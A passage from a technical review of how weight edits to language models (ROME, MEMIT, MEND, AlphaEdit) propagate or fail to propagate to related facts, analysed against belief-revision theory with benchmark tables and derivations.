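Zhong and colleagues kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall every unedited fact in it, before and after the change. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of each question, and the model passed if it answered any of them correctly, which is a lenient standard. The main test used 3,000 cases with counterfactual edits. A second set contained 1,868 real changes recorded in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, and its last column is for prompts that encouraged the model to write out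 its reasoning step by step.

| Edits and method | Cases with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, before editing | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Counterfactual, ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| Counterfactual, MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Counterfactual, MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Real changes, before editing | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Real changes, ROME | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
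| Real changes, MEMIT | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Real changes, MEND | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |

The first two columns of figures matter most for closure. After MEMIT's counterfactual edits, GPT-J could output every premise in 91.3 per cent of cases but produced the conclusion in 7 per cent. On Levi's account of belief sets, a person who did this would be violating her own commitments.

Before editing, GPT-J could recall every premise but still missed the old conclusion in about 60 per cent of cases. Even its 40.5 per cent accuracy may overstate its ability to reason, since some of the old conclusions could have appeared directly in its training text, while most of the counterfactual ones appear nowhere. The edits removed most of this limited ability, but they did not cause all of the 93 per cent error rate that followed.

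Writing out the steps helped ROME on counterfactual edits and MEND on real changes. MEND came within nine points of the unedited model, which Zhong and colleagues tentatively attributed to its strength with particular relations, such as head of state. Once the model has written "Rishi Sunak", it can retrieve his wife's name as it would in any other text. This suggests that the new fact is often available to the model, but that the model fails to use it when it has to combine the steps internally.

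Larger batches of edits made the results worse. When Zhong and colleagues applied the edits from all 3,000 counterfactual cases together, MEMIT's score with written steps fell from 11.8 to 5.4 per cent. The figures here come from a version of the test set that they repaired in September 2024 because edits from different cases conflicted.

Later studies of multi-hop editing have improved their scoring more than they have moved to newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) compares its method with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J and two other models from the same period, but it also counts each wording of a question separately, which is stricter than accepting the best of three. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also uses GPT-J. It separates two-hop questions into 240 where the edited fact comes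 first and 359 where it comes second, and scores the edited step, the unedited step and the full question individually. This is useful because a wrong final answer could mean that the edit failed under a new wording, that it damaged the other fact, or that the model could produce both facts but did not combine them.

### Categories and reversed questions

An edit can also move something into a new category. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) contains 976 handwritten edits of this kind, covering animals, plants, food, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. If an edit makes the Siamese a kind of dog, the model should choose "bark" over "chirp", "meow" and "moo" to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is". Properties that cats and dogs share, such as having fur, should stay the same.

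They edited Llama-2 7B with fine-tuning, ROME and an in-context prompt, and gave the same multiple-choice questions to 19 people. All figures are percentages.

| | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category accepted | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

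Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so fine-tuning changed the category but nothing that depends on it. ROME did better than chance. TAXI, unlike RippleEdits, also counts failed edits, which made up 22 per cent of ROME's total. But even if those had all scored zero on the properties that should change, the successful edits would have averaged only about 55 per cent. Less familiar subjects were slightly easier to edit than familiar ones (45 per cent against 40 for ROME), which is consistent with the effect of fame in RippleEdits.

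The human score is a weaker benchmark for belief revision than it looks, because Powell and colleagues told participants to imagine both that the subject belonged to the new category and that it inherited the category's properties. The in-context prompt gave the model only the first instruction. The result shows that people can find the intended answers once they know the rule, but it doesn't show that they would revise their own beliefs so neatly.

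Powell and colleagues then reversed the questions. After an edit that makes the Labrador a type of cow, the model had to complete "One type of cow is a". ROME's success rate fell from 78 per cent on the edited fact to 10 per cent on the reversed question, and fine-tuning's fell from 98 to 5. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME works in only one direction. In-context editing scored 100 per cent, but Powell and colleagues distrust this result because the word "Labrador" was already in the prompt, and language models tend to repeat words they have just read. They suspect that reversed questions also inflated the in-context scores on RippleEdits.

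### Strict and probable consequences

"A Labrador is a type of cow" entails that one type of cow is a Labrador. Who the prime minister is also entails who his wife is, provided that the model keeps its belief about whom he married. Closure under consequence covers both cases, so it applies to the reversed questions on category membership, to MQuAKE and to the two compositionality tests in RippleEdits.

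TAXI's other questions cover both properties that all members of a category share, such as dogs being mammals, and properties that are only typical, such as dogs barking and playing fetch. Someone who learned that the Siamese is a dog could reasonably conclude that this breed of dog meows instead of barking.

The "logical" rules in RippleEdits also have exceptions. One rule gives siblings the same mother, which is false of half-siblings who share a father. The rule also conflicts with Cohen and colleagues' example of relation specificity, in which Prince's mother stays the same after an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe his sibling. In their opening example, Lionel Messi's country of residence changes with his football club, although a player can live across a border from his club.

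AGM models acceptance but not degrees of belief, so it does not require an agent to accept conclusions that are merely likely. Under the usual Bayesian standard for degrees of belief, an agent assigns a probability to each claim, and new evidence changes the probabilities of other claims according to how they depend on it. A model that misses a probable consequence may violate this standard without violating closure. Testing for such violations properly requires knowing what the probabilities ought to be, and nobody knows this for facts about the real world.

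### An experiment with exact probabilities

Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by creating an artificial world. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering about 47,000 subjects and ten relations, and made five of the relations depend on the other five. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. About a fifth of the facts depend on another fact in this way, and the model has to memorise the rest.

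Hase and colleagues used these facts to generate a corpus of 204 million tokens in a simple formal language. Each fact appears in ten short sentences, of which at least six name the correct object and the others may name a wrong one. Other sentences label statements as true or false or combine them using "and", "or" and "not". They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch on about five passes through this corpus. The model learned more than 90 per cent of the facts.

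They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to serve as the rational agent. It works mostly by counting. Every possible object starts with one imaginary observation, and each sentence that names an object adds one more, so

p(object | subject, relation) = (1 + count of that object) / (sum of the same quantity over all objects).

For a dependent fact, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

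p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | university) × p(university | person),

where the sum runs over all universities. An edit counts as a new observation with just enough weight to raise the probability of the new object to at least 0.95.

An example with invented numbers shows how an edit should propagate. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who studied at university A are politicians, compared with 5 per cent at university B. An edit moves someone from B to A and leaves a 5 per cent chance that the old record was right. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.67. Politician should become the model's most likely answer if no other occupation is nearly as probable, although the edit doesn't prove that she is one.

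Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix to add to them. They restricted that matrix to rank one and applied it to the second matrix of the feed-forward modules, the kind that ROME edits. They describe the method as extremely similar to ROME, although it has no term that protects the values of other keys. Each edit took 40 training steps.

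The test set has 5,000 cases, and the table covers those in which the edit should change the most likely answer about a dependent fact. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the Bayesian model's most likely answer, and error is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

| Question | Accuracy before, after | Error before, after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.04 |
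| The dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.59 |
| The edited relation for another subject | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.21, 0.20 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.34, 0.34 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 almost certainly happened because the model kept its old answer when the correct answer changed, not because the edit damaged the model. In the case that Hase and colleagues show in detail, an edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied. Her most likely occupation should then change from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model does not make the change. They don't count how often the old answer persisted across all cases, but another result supports this explanation. When an edit only corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn, so that the dependent answer could stay the same, accuracy on the dependent fact fell only from 1.00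 to 0.97.

The model therefore changed too little. Its answers about other subjects barely changed, so these edits would do very well on the usual locality tests. ROME's failures on RippleEdits were different, because the model still gave the old answer in only about a quarter of them.

The scores don't show whether the unedited model had learned to infer a person's occupation from their place of education. It might have memorised each occupation separately, in which case the edit didn't block an inference that the model would otherwise have made, and the 0.01 would be weaker evidence about revision. The model was also very small, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better.

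Their tests of strict logic address this sort of doubt by also measuring the model's errors before editing. For a statement A and its negation, the model's probabilities should satisfy p(not A) = 1 − p(A). The average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. The errors for "and" and "or" were 0.34 and 0.21, both before and after editing. (The formulas for these two treat the statements as independent, which is reasonable because the second statement was chosen at random.) The model had never learned what "not", "and" and "or" mean, so the edit could not have destroyed its understanding of them.

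A fourth test did show an effect of editing. The probability that the model completes a sentence with a given object should equal the probability that it calls the completed sentence true. The gap between the two grew from 0.40 to 0.52 because editing raised the first probability, its training target, without raising the second by as much.

### Newer models and edits that never took hold

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran MEMIT on two conventional models, LLaMA-3 (eight billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (seven billion), and on two masked diffusion models of about the same size, LLaDA and Dream. Conventional models generate text from left to right, while masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, starting with the highest-confidence predictions.

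MEMIT needed only small adaptations for the new architecture, and edits worked best in the same place as in conventional models, the early and middle feed-forward modules at the last token of the subject. When the object was one token long, edits succeeded in 92 per cent of cases on LLaDA and 97 per cent on Dream. With four tokens, success fell to 27 and 34 per cent, but was still 89 per cent on LLaMA-3 and 95 per cent on Qwen2.5. This drop would hardly show up in tests on CounterFact, because almost all of its objects are a single token for these models.

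Park and Jo traced much of the problem to the search for the new value, which considers only the completely blank answer. When they filled in the first correct token of an answer that LLaDA would otherwise have predicted in full, at least one of the remaining predictions was wrong in 33 to 53 per cent of cases. After an edit whose target was "trance", for example, the model might produce "dance". Including partly filled answers in the search raised success on four-token objects to 73 per cent for LLaDA and 80 per cent for Dream. On LLaDA, the same correction raised success from 34 to 91 per cent for AlphaEdit, a newer method that restricts the weight change to directions that do not affect preserved knowledge.

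These edits fail AGM's success postulate before any question of closure arises. They also make propagation harder to measure. Park and Jo ran 100 edits from the popular group of RippleEdits on each model and scored only the edits that succeeded, as the benchmark requires. The figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Edits that took hold | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Relation specificity |
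|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, MEMIT | 44 | 19 | 45 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5, MEMIT | 99 | 6 | 39 | 41 |
| LLaDA, adapted MEMIT | 18 | 33 | 67 | 65 |
| LLaDA, with the correction | 58 | 14 | 83 | 73 |
| Dream, adapted MEMIT | 20 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Dream, with the correction | 70 | 22 | 70 | 51 |

The correction more than halved average logical generalization on both diffusion models, but each row averages over a different set of edits. Many more edits succeeded with the correction, and Park and Jo note that the additional ones were generally harder. Among facts that both versions edited successfully, logical generalization did not change, at 33 per cent for LLaDA and 50 per cent for Dream, though these comparisons rest on only nine and eight facts, respectively.

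The original RippleEdits scores have the same weakness, because Cohen and colleagues also selected the successful edits separately for each model and method. A method that succeeds only on easy edits can therefore appear to propagate them well. MQuAKE and TAXI avoid this by counting every edit, but their scores don't separate edits that failed from edits that succeeded without carrying through to their consequences. Selection distorts Park and Jo's scores least for Qwen2.5, because 99 of its 100 edits succeeded. Qwen2.5 passed 6 per cent of the logical generalization tests.

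## What else changes when one fact is edited, and why?

Editing a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should not change its answers about the tower's height or the Louvre's location, or its command of English. Experimenters have found unintended changes of all three kinds: to other facts about the edited subject, to facts about similar subjects and to general language ability. The amount of change depends heavily on the editing method, the number of edits and how they question the model.

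### Other facts about the same subject

The other facts about an edit's subject are the most likely to change, because the model looks them up with the key whose value the edit replaced. For example, Meng and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place Pierre Curie, a physicist, in the field of medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. Someone who learned only that Curie worked in medicine would have no reason to believe either claim. AGM's postulates alone don't rule out adopting these beliefs, but any sensible ranking of possible worlds would.

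*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measures how common such damage is. For each RippleEdits edit to GPT-J, it calculates the share of facts that should change and do change to the right answer. It also calculates the share of facts that should stay the same but that the model answers correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards. These facts mostly concern the edited subject, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit to his team. The table gives the average rates as percentages. PMET is closely related to MEMIT, GLAME uses a knowledge graph to plan related changes, and AlphaEdit is designed to keep the update from affecting preserved knowledge.

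| Editor | Should change, and did | Should stay, but broke |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

Every editor broke more than half of the facts it should have preserved. The propagation rates are higher than those Cohen and colleagues reported, but the two studies build their sets of related facts differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. GLAME did best on both measures, so better propagation doesn't necessarily mean more damage. AlphaEdit propagated almost as well as GLAME but did the most damage of the five.

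### Facts about similar subjects

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test facts a little further from the edited one. For example, after an edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model should still give "French" a higher probability than "English" as Montesquieu's mother tongue.

On this test, ROME is far more local than the methods it was compared with. A ROME edit lowers GPT-2 XL's score by less than three points from 78.1 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning lowers it to 40.4 and MEND to 37.9. After the edit to Curie, the model edited with MEND also gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as medicine, while the one edited with ROME gave astronomy, the same wrong answer as the unedited model. Fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change scored 70.3 per cent, but it produced the new answer for only 48.7 per cent of rephrased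 prompts, compared with 96.4 for ROME.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that these prompts were too easy. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". They called this the problem of "loud facts".

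The CounterFact+ benchmark differs from CounterFact only in putting the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. In one example, the prompt begins with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the model must then complete "The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the edit's new object.

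| Model and editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The extra sentence also lowers the unedited models' scores, by 20 to 26 points, possibly because language models tend to repeat recent text. A fair comparison therefore uses the same prompts for edited and unedited models. ROME lowers GPT-J's score by 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+, and GPT-2 XL's by 2 and 38.

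The neighbourhood score compares only two words, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. It is Σ P(w) log(P(w)/P∗(w)), where P(w) and P∗(w) are the probabilities that the unedited and edited models give to the next word w, and it is zero when those probabilities are identical. On GPT-J, moving from CounterFact to CounterFact+ raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but by only about 60 per cent for constrained fine-tuning.

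The two benchmarks probably detect different kinds of interference. The original prompt names only Montesquieu, so the edit can affect the answer only if his key overlaps with Darrieux's. The CounterFact+ prompt also names Darrieux, so the model retrieves the edited value itself, and later attention layers can carry it into the answer about Montesquieu. ROME optimises that value to produce "English" after the edited prompt, with no penalty for affecting the output when the text moves on to someone else. A low score on CounterFact+ may therefore depend less on how far the update spreads through the matrix than on how strongly the new value affects later layers. Both kinds of interference would matter in ordinary use, since most texts about Darrieux also mention other people.

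### Facts with no visible connection

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* took about 30,000 triples from a large knowledge graph, a network in which each fact links two entities. It edited some of them and measured how perplexity changed on facts one link away, two links away, and not connected to the edit. It then repeated the measurement on a second graph, which links two facts if the model represents them similarly. These are the results for MEMIT after 200 edits, where a positive number means the model got worse at predicting the facts.

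| Edits and graph | One link | Two links | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered edits, knowledge graph | −0.66 | 0.34 | 2.61 |
| Clustered edits, similarity graph | 1.18 | 0.31 | −0.80 |
| Scattered edits, knowledge graph | 1.08 | 1.42 | 4.05 |
| Scattered edits, similarity graph | 1.54 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

MEMIT did the most harm to facts that were unconnected to the edits in the knowledge graph and to facts that were nearest to the edits in the similarity graph. Runs of 50 edits show the same pattern. The differences are small, but they suggest that the knowledge graph is a poor guide to where the damage occurs. A test that only follows factual links from the edit, as RippleEdits does, would miss most of the damage.

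Research on unlearning offers a parallel on a much larger scale, since unlearning methods try to remove a whole area of knowledge, usually because it is dangerous. *RippleBench* starts from 1,273 questions about biological weapons and identifies 584 underlying topics. For each topic, it retrieves the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and has a language model write five multiple-choice questions about each article. Filtering and removing duplicates leaves 352,961 questions at graded distances from the target. The study used them to test eight unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

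All eight methods lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations had tested the same methods on a general-knowledge exam and reported only minimal losses.

The models also lost much less accuracy on topics right next to the target than on the original weapons questions. *RippleBench* takes this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. This is rather like an edit that changes a fact but not its consequences. The parallel is limited, because unlearning is meant to cause some loss near the target, so the curve mixes wanted and unwanted change. Two articles can also be similar without being logically dependent. The seven nearest neighbours of the herbicide Agent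 Orange include a music album of the same name, a food dye and the blood orange.

### General abilities after one edit and after many

A single edit usually does little harm to a model's general abilities. Meng and colleagues measured fluency by the variety of word pairs and triples in generated text, which drops when a model repeats itself. One ROME edit lowered GPT-2 XL's score from 626.6 to 621.9 and GPT-J's from 621.8 to 620.1.

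Making many edits in sequence can degrade a model, as already indicated by the sudden collapse of ROME and the slower decline that *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* found in MEMIT. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, 50 clustered ROME edits raised perplexity by 65 to 99 points, depending on distance in the knowledge graph, and 50 scattered ones raised it by 666 to 1,017. MEMIT stayed within about four points of the unedited model, even after 200 edits, but held up less well over a longer series. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, *Revisiting Ripple Effects* reports GPT-J fluency scores of 577 with ROME and 539 with MEMIT. For the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the scores are 426 and 422. On the older zsRE benchmark, LLaMA-3 edited with ROME gave the new answer for only 1.9 per cent of the edits.

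These results differ in kind from the low scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which concern whether single edits succeed under realistic conditions. They are also hard to describe in terms of belief revision. A model that repeats itself endlessly has lost the ability to express any beliefs, rather than adopted a distant set of beliefs over a near one, and AGM has no postulate about that. Collapse is good evidence that an editor damages models, but damage to facts in a model that still writes normally is better evidence about minimal change.

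### How one update reaches other facts

When an editor changes the weights to make one answer more likely, it also changes the probabilities of other answers, and calculus gives a first estimate of how much. Write ∇P(x) for the gradient of an answer's probability, which is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest. A small step of size η in this direction changes the probability of another answer y by approximately

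η ∇P(x) · ∇P(y).

If the two gradients point the same way, both answers become more likely. If they are perpendicular, the second answer hardly moves.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this idea into a predictor called GradSim, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

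where q is a question and a its answer. They applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and to LLaMA-2, with seven billion parameters, using edits from RippleEdits. For each fact that ought to change, they compared GradSim with how much more probable the correct new answer became. The correlation reached 0.85, so edits carried through mainly to those consequences whose gradients resembled their own. For facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation.

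For a single weight matrix, the dot product of the gradients has a simple form that connects it with ROME's algebra. Suppose a prompt retrieves its answer through W with key k. The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to W is then gkᵀ, where g is the change in the value that would help the answer most. For two prompts, the dot product is

(gₓ · g_y)(kₓ · k_y).

An update therefore affects a second fact to the extent that the two facts' keys overlap and the same change in value would help both answers. ROME's interference formula also depends on key overlap. Two questions about the Eiffel Tower share a key, so only the effect of the value change differs between them. Pushing the tower's value towards "Rome" will also promote "Italy" if later layers read the two words from similar directions, and it will disturb the answer about the tower's height if they read the height from an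 overlapping direction. Neither factor measures whether one fact follows from the other.

Superposition, the packing of more facts than dimensions, is one reason why keys overlap. A rough calculation shows why this overlap might be harmless for one edit but harmful for many. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 1/80 for the 6,400 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's keys. Ignoring the covariance matrix C, one edit would therefore shift an unrelated fact's value by just over 1 per cent of the change it makes to the edited fact's value. If successive shifts point in independent directions, N edits of equal size add up to √(N/6,400) times one edit, or about 40 per cent after 1,000 edits and 100 per cent after 6,400. One study found that ROME had completely lost its locality after 25 edits, when this figure is only about 6 per cent. Random overlap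 can't explain such an early collapse, so either real keys must cluster more than random ones or the updates must grow. ROME's unstable implementation may well have caused that growth.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* measures the similarity of two facts without gradients, as the cosine between their hidden states, cos(hᵢ, hⱼ). It takes each hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, in the deepest layer that causal tracing associates with recalling facts. The study assembled 11,427 facts from three datasets and sampled 1,000 pairs for each of three models. After editing one fact in each pair with five methods, it compared the similarity scores with how much the model's whole output changed for the other fact and how much the log-probability of that fact's original answer changed.

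The table lists the predictors. Key proximity is the similarity between an edit's key and the keys of nearby facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* compared this similarity with the two rates described earlier.

| Predictor | What it was tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim (Qin and colleagues) | Gain in the right answer, for facts that should change | Correlation up to 0.85 |
| GradSim (Qin and colleagues) | The same gain, for facts that should stay | No significant correlation |
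| GradSim (*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*) | Size of change in any watched fact | Rank correlation 0.31–0.69 |
| Hidden-state similarity (*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*) | Size of change in any watched fact | Rank correlation 0.70–0.92 |
| Key proximity (*Revisiting Ripple Effects*) | Breakage of facts that should stay | More breakage at closer range |
| Key proximity (*Revisiting Ripple Effects*) | Propagation to facts that should change | Highest at moderate range |

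The high scores for hidden-state similarity should be discounted somewhat, because *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* chose its pairs to cover effects from very small to very large, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. Both of its outcomes measure the size of a change but not whether the change was right, so a correct consequence counts the same as damage. GradSim did best at a different task, predicting which consequences an edit would reach.

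Editors probably could not avoid the spread by writing each edit where the model stores the old fact, because causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Hase and colleagues (2023) found the same with other editing methods and other measures of an edit's quality. They then tried four variants of the editing problem, looking for a connection between tracing results and edit success. The connection was clearest in "fact forcing", where the editor must make the model give the correct answer even though noise obscures the subject, as in causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

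### Why two-step questions are hard to reach

Edits may also fail to change related answers because a transformer's layers run in order. ROME's edit to GPT-2 XL takes effect at layer 18, at the last token of the subject's name. A question about the building that houses Le Jules Verne never names the Eiffel Tower. If the model identifies the building only after layer 18, it has already passed the matrix that holds the new location. It must then rely on later, unedited layers, which may still contribute the old answer. In GPT-J, causal tracing places many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually make their edits. It places some of them at layers 16 to 20.

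The same problem arises when the edited fact comes first. When a user asks for the mayor of the city where the tower stands, the model may get "Rome" from the edited value too late to look up Rome's mayor in the middle layers.

This explanation is inferred from the architecture, but it fits two earlier results. ROME did equally badly on the two compositionality tests in RippleEdits, although only one of them names the edited subject. In MQuAKE, ROME did better on counterfactual edits when the model wrote out its reasoning, which lets the model process each intermediate name from the first layer upwards. The gain was modest, so layer order is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

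### Where similarity and logic come apart

All this suggests that edits spread according to how similarly the model represents facts, not whether the facts logically depend on each other. This is hard to test because similarity and logical dependence often coincide. A city and its country are logically connected, but they also often appear together in text, so a model will probably represent them similarly. The informative cases involve facts that are represented similarly but are not logically connected, or the reverse. Qin and colleagues examined three such cases, using an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria.

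Negation is the clearest example. After an edit to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements contradict each other but share nearly all their words. Their gradients were very similar, and the edit changed their likelihoods almost proportionally.

Translation is the reverse case, because the content is the same and the representation differs. Qin and colleagues took Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, edited facts in one language, and asked about them in the other. The edits carried over poorly, and most gradient similarities were close to zero. An agent who understood both languages and satisfied AGM's postulate of syntax independence would treat a sentence and its translation alike.

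In the third case, the model gives the edit's new object as the answer to a related question. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, it outputs "Syria" instead of "Arabic". GradSim was higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic", so the update promoted the word it was trained to produce more than the answer that follows from the edit.

An edit to a statement seldom carries over to its reverse, even when the statement entails it. Li, Arous and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models* that editing methods are sensitive to how a fact is worded and weak at inferring its implications. The damage from MEMIT edits followed the similarity graph, not the graph of factual connections.

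Similarity between facts sometimes helps an edit propagate correctly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* found that most editors did better on related facts that had already moved together with the edited fact during the model's original training. Logical relations can therefore influence an update indirectly, when training has made the related facts similar. But too much similarity may hinder propagation, because facts with nearly the same key may need different new values, which a single matrix has trouble producing.

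The curves in *RippleBench* hardly changed from one model to the next. ELM produced nearly the same pattern in four model families. The way effects spread may therefore depend on the method rather than on how a particular model represents facts. But models trained on similar text may represent facts in similar ways, which could also explain the result.

Almost all the evidence is correlational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge about their own. A better test would reduce the overlap between facts and check whether edits then do less damage.

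### AlphaEdit: removing the overlap

*AlphaEdit* (2024) comes close to such an intervention. It is also the main reply to the charge that weight edits inevitably spread. Let K₀ contain the keys of knowledge that the editor wants to preserve, and let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the directions that none of those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit allows only weight changes that satisfy Δ = ΔP. It follows that

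ΔK₀ = ΔPK₀ = 0,

and W returns exactly what it returned before for every preserved key. Among the permitted changes, AlphaEdit picks the one that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + ‖Δ‖².

As with MEMIT, K₁ holds the new keys and R the changes wanted in their values. K_p holds the keys of previous edits, which later edits should not undo. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

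MEMIT penalises changes at the old keys, while AlphaEdit uses a projection, P, to prevent them. In practice it can do this only approximately. If the preserved keys spanned every dimension, as ROME's formula requires of its sampled keys, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. AlphaEdit therefore has to allow changes in directions that the preserved keys use only weakly.

In the earlier example with two-component keys, the tower's key was (1, 0) and the Louvre's was (0.6, 0.8), and without C the Louvre's value changed by 60 per cent as much as the tower's. If we protect the Louvre's key completely and still require the tower's new value to hold exactly, the Louvre's value doesn't change. But the value for the key (0, 1), which the simple update left alone, now changes by 75 per cent as much as the tower's, in the opposite direction. The matrix has to change more to achieve the same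 edit, because it can use only the part of the tower's key that doesn't overlap with the Louvre's, and this larger change affects the values for unprotected keys.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects* derives a general limit of this kind. Let B be the most by which Δ can stretch any vector, let d be the cosine between the edited key k∗ and a preserved key, and suppose the preserved key's value must not change at all. Only the component of k∗ perpendicular to the preserved key can then contribute to the edit, and its length is ‖k∗‖√(1 − d²). The largest possible change r in the edited value therefore satisfies

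‖r‖ ≤ B‖k∗‖√(1 − d²).

The edit keeps 80 per cent of its possible strength when d = 0.6, but only 31 per cent when d = 0.95. Other facts about the same subject use nearly the same key, so d is close to 1 and the edit loses almost all its strength. Projection can therefore protect facts about the Louvre from an edit to the Eiffel Tower, but not other facts about the tower, such as its height.

The results match this analysis fairly well. AlphaEdit does best on facts about different subjects after a long series of edits, where the other methods do worst. The table shows CounterFact scores (in per cent) from *Revisiting Ripple Effects* after 2,000 sequential edit requests. Each request also included some related facts, so the test is harder than 2,000 isolated edits.

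| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 56.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8 | 94.9 | 61.9 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 95.9 | 73.6 |
| LLaMA-3, ROME | 61.5 | 57.6 | 45.4 |
| LLaMA-3, MEMIT | 62.6 | 61.5 | 47.4 |
| LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit | 97.8 | 93.6 | 65.6 |

AlphaEdit also prevented the collapse in fluency, with scores of 612 on GPT-J and 616 on LLaMA-3. Reducing the overlap between keys reduces the damage that builds up over many edits, which is good evidence that the overlap causes much of that damage. But GPT-J's neighbourhood score still falls by roughly nine points under AlphaEdit, from about 83 per cent before any editing.

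AlphaEdit has a mixed record on facts about the edited subject. In one comparison, it broke 71.2 per cent of the facts that GPT-J should have preserved, more than any other editor. In a separate test of relation specificity, it did better than ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J and LLaMA-3, but worse on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where it scored 31.8 per cent compared with 39.0 for ROME and 39.7 for MEMIT. The changes AlphaEdit causes still tend to be larger where hidden states are more similar. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* reports a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.88 between hidden-state similarity and the size of the change for AlphaEdit, about as high as for the other editors.

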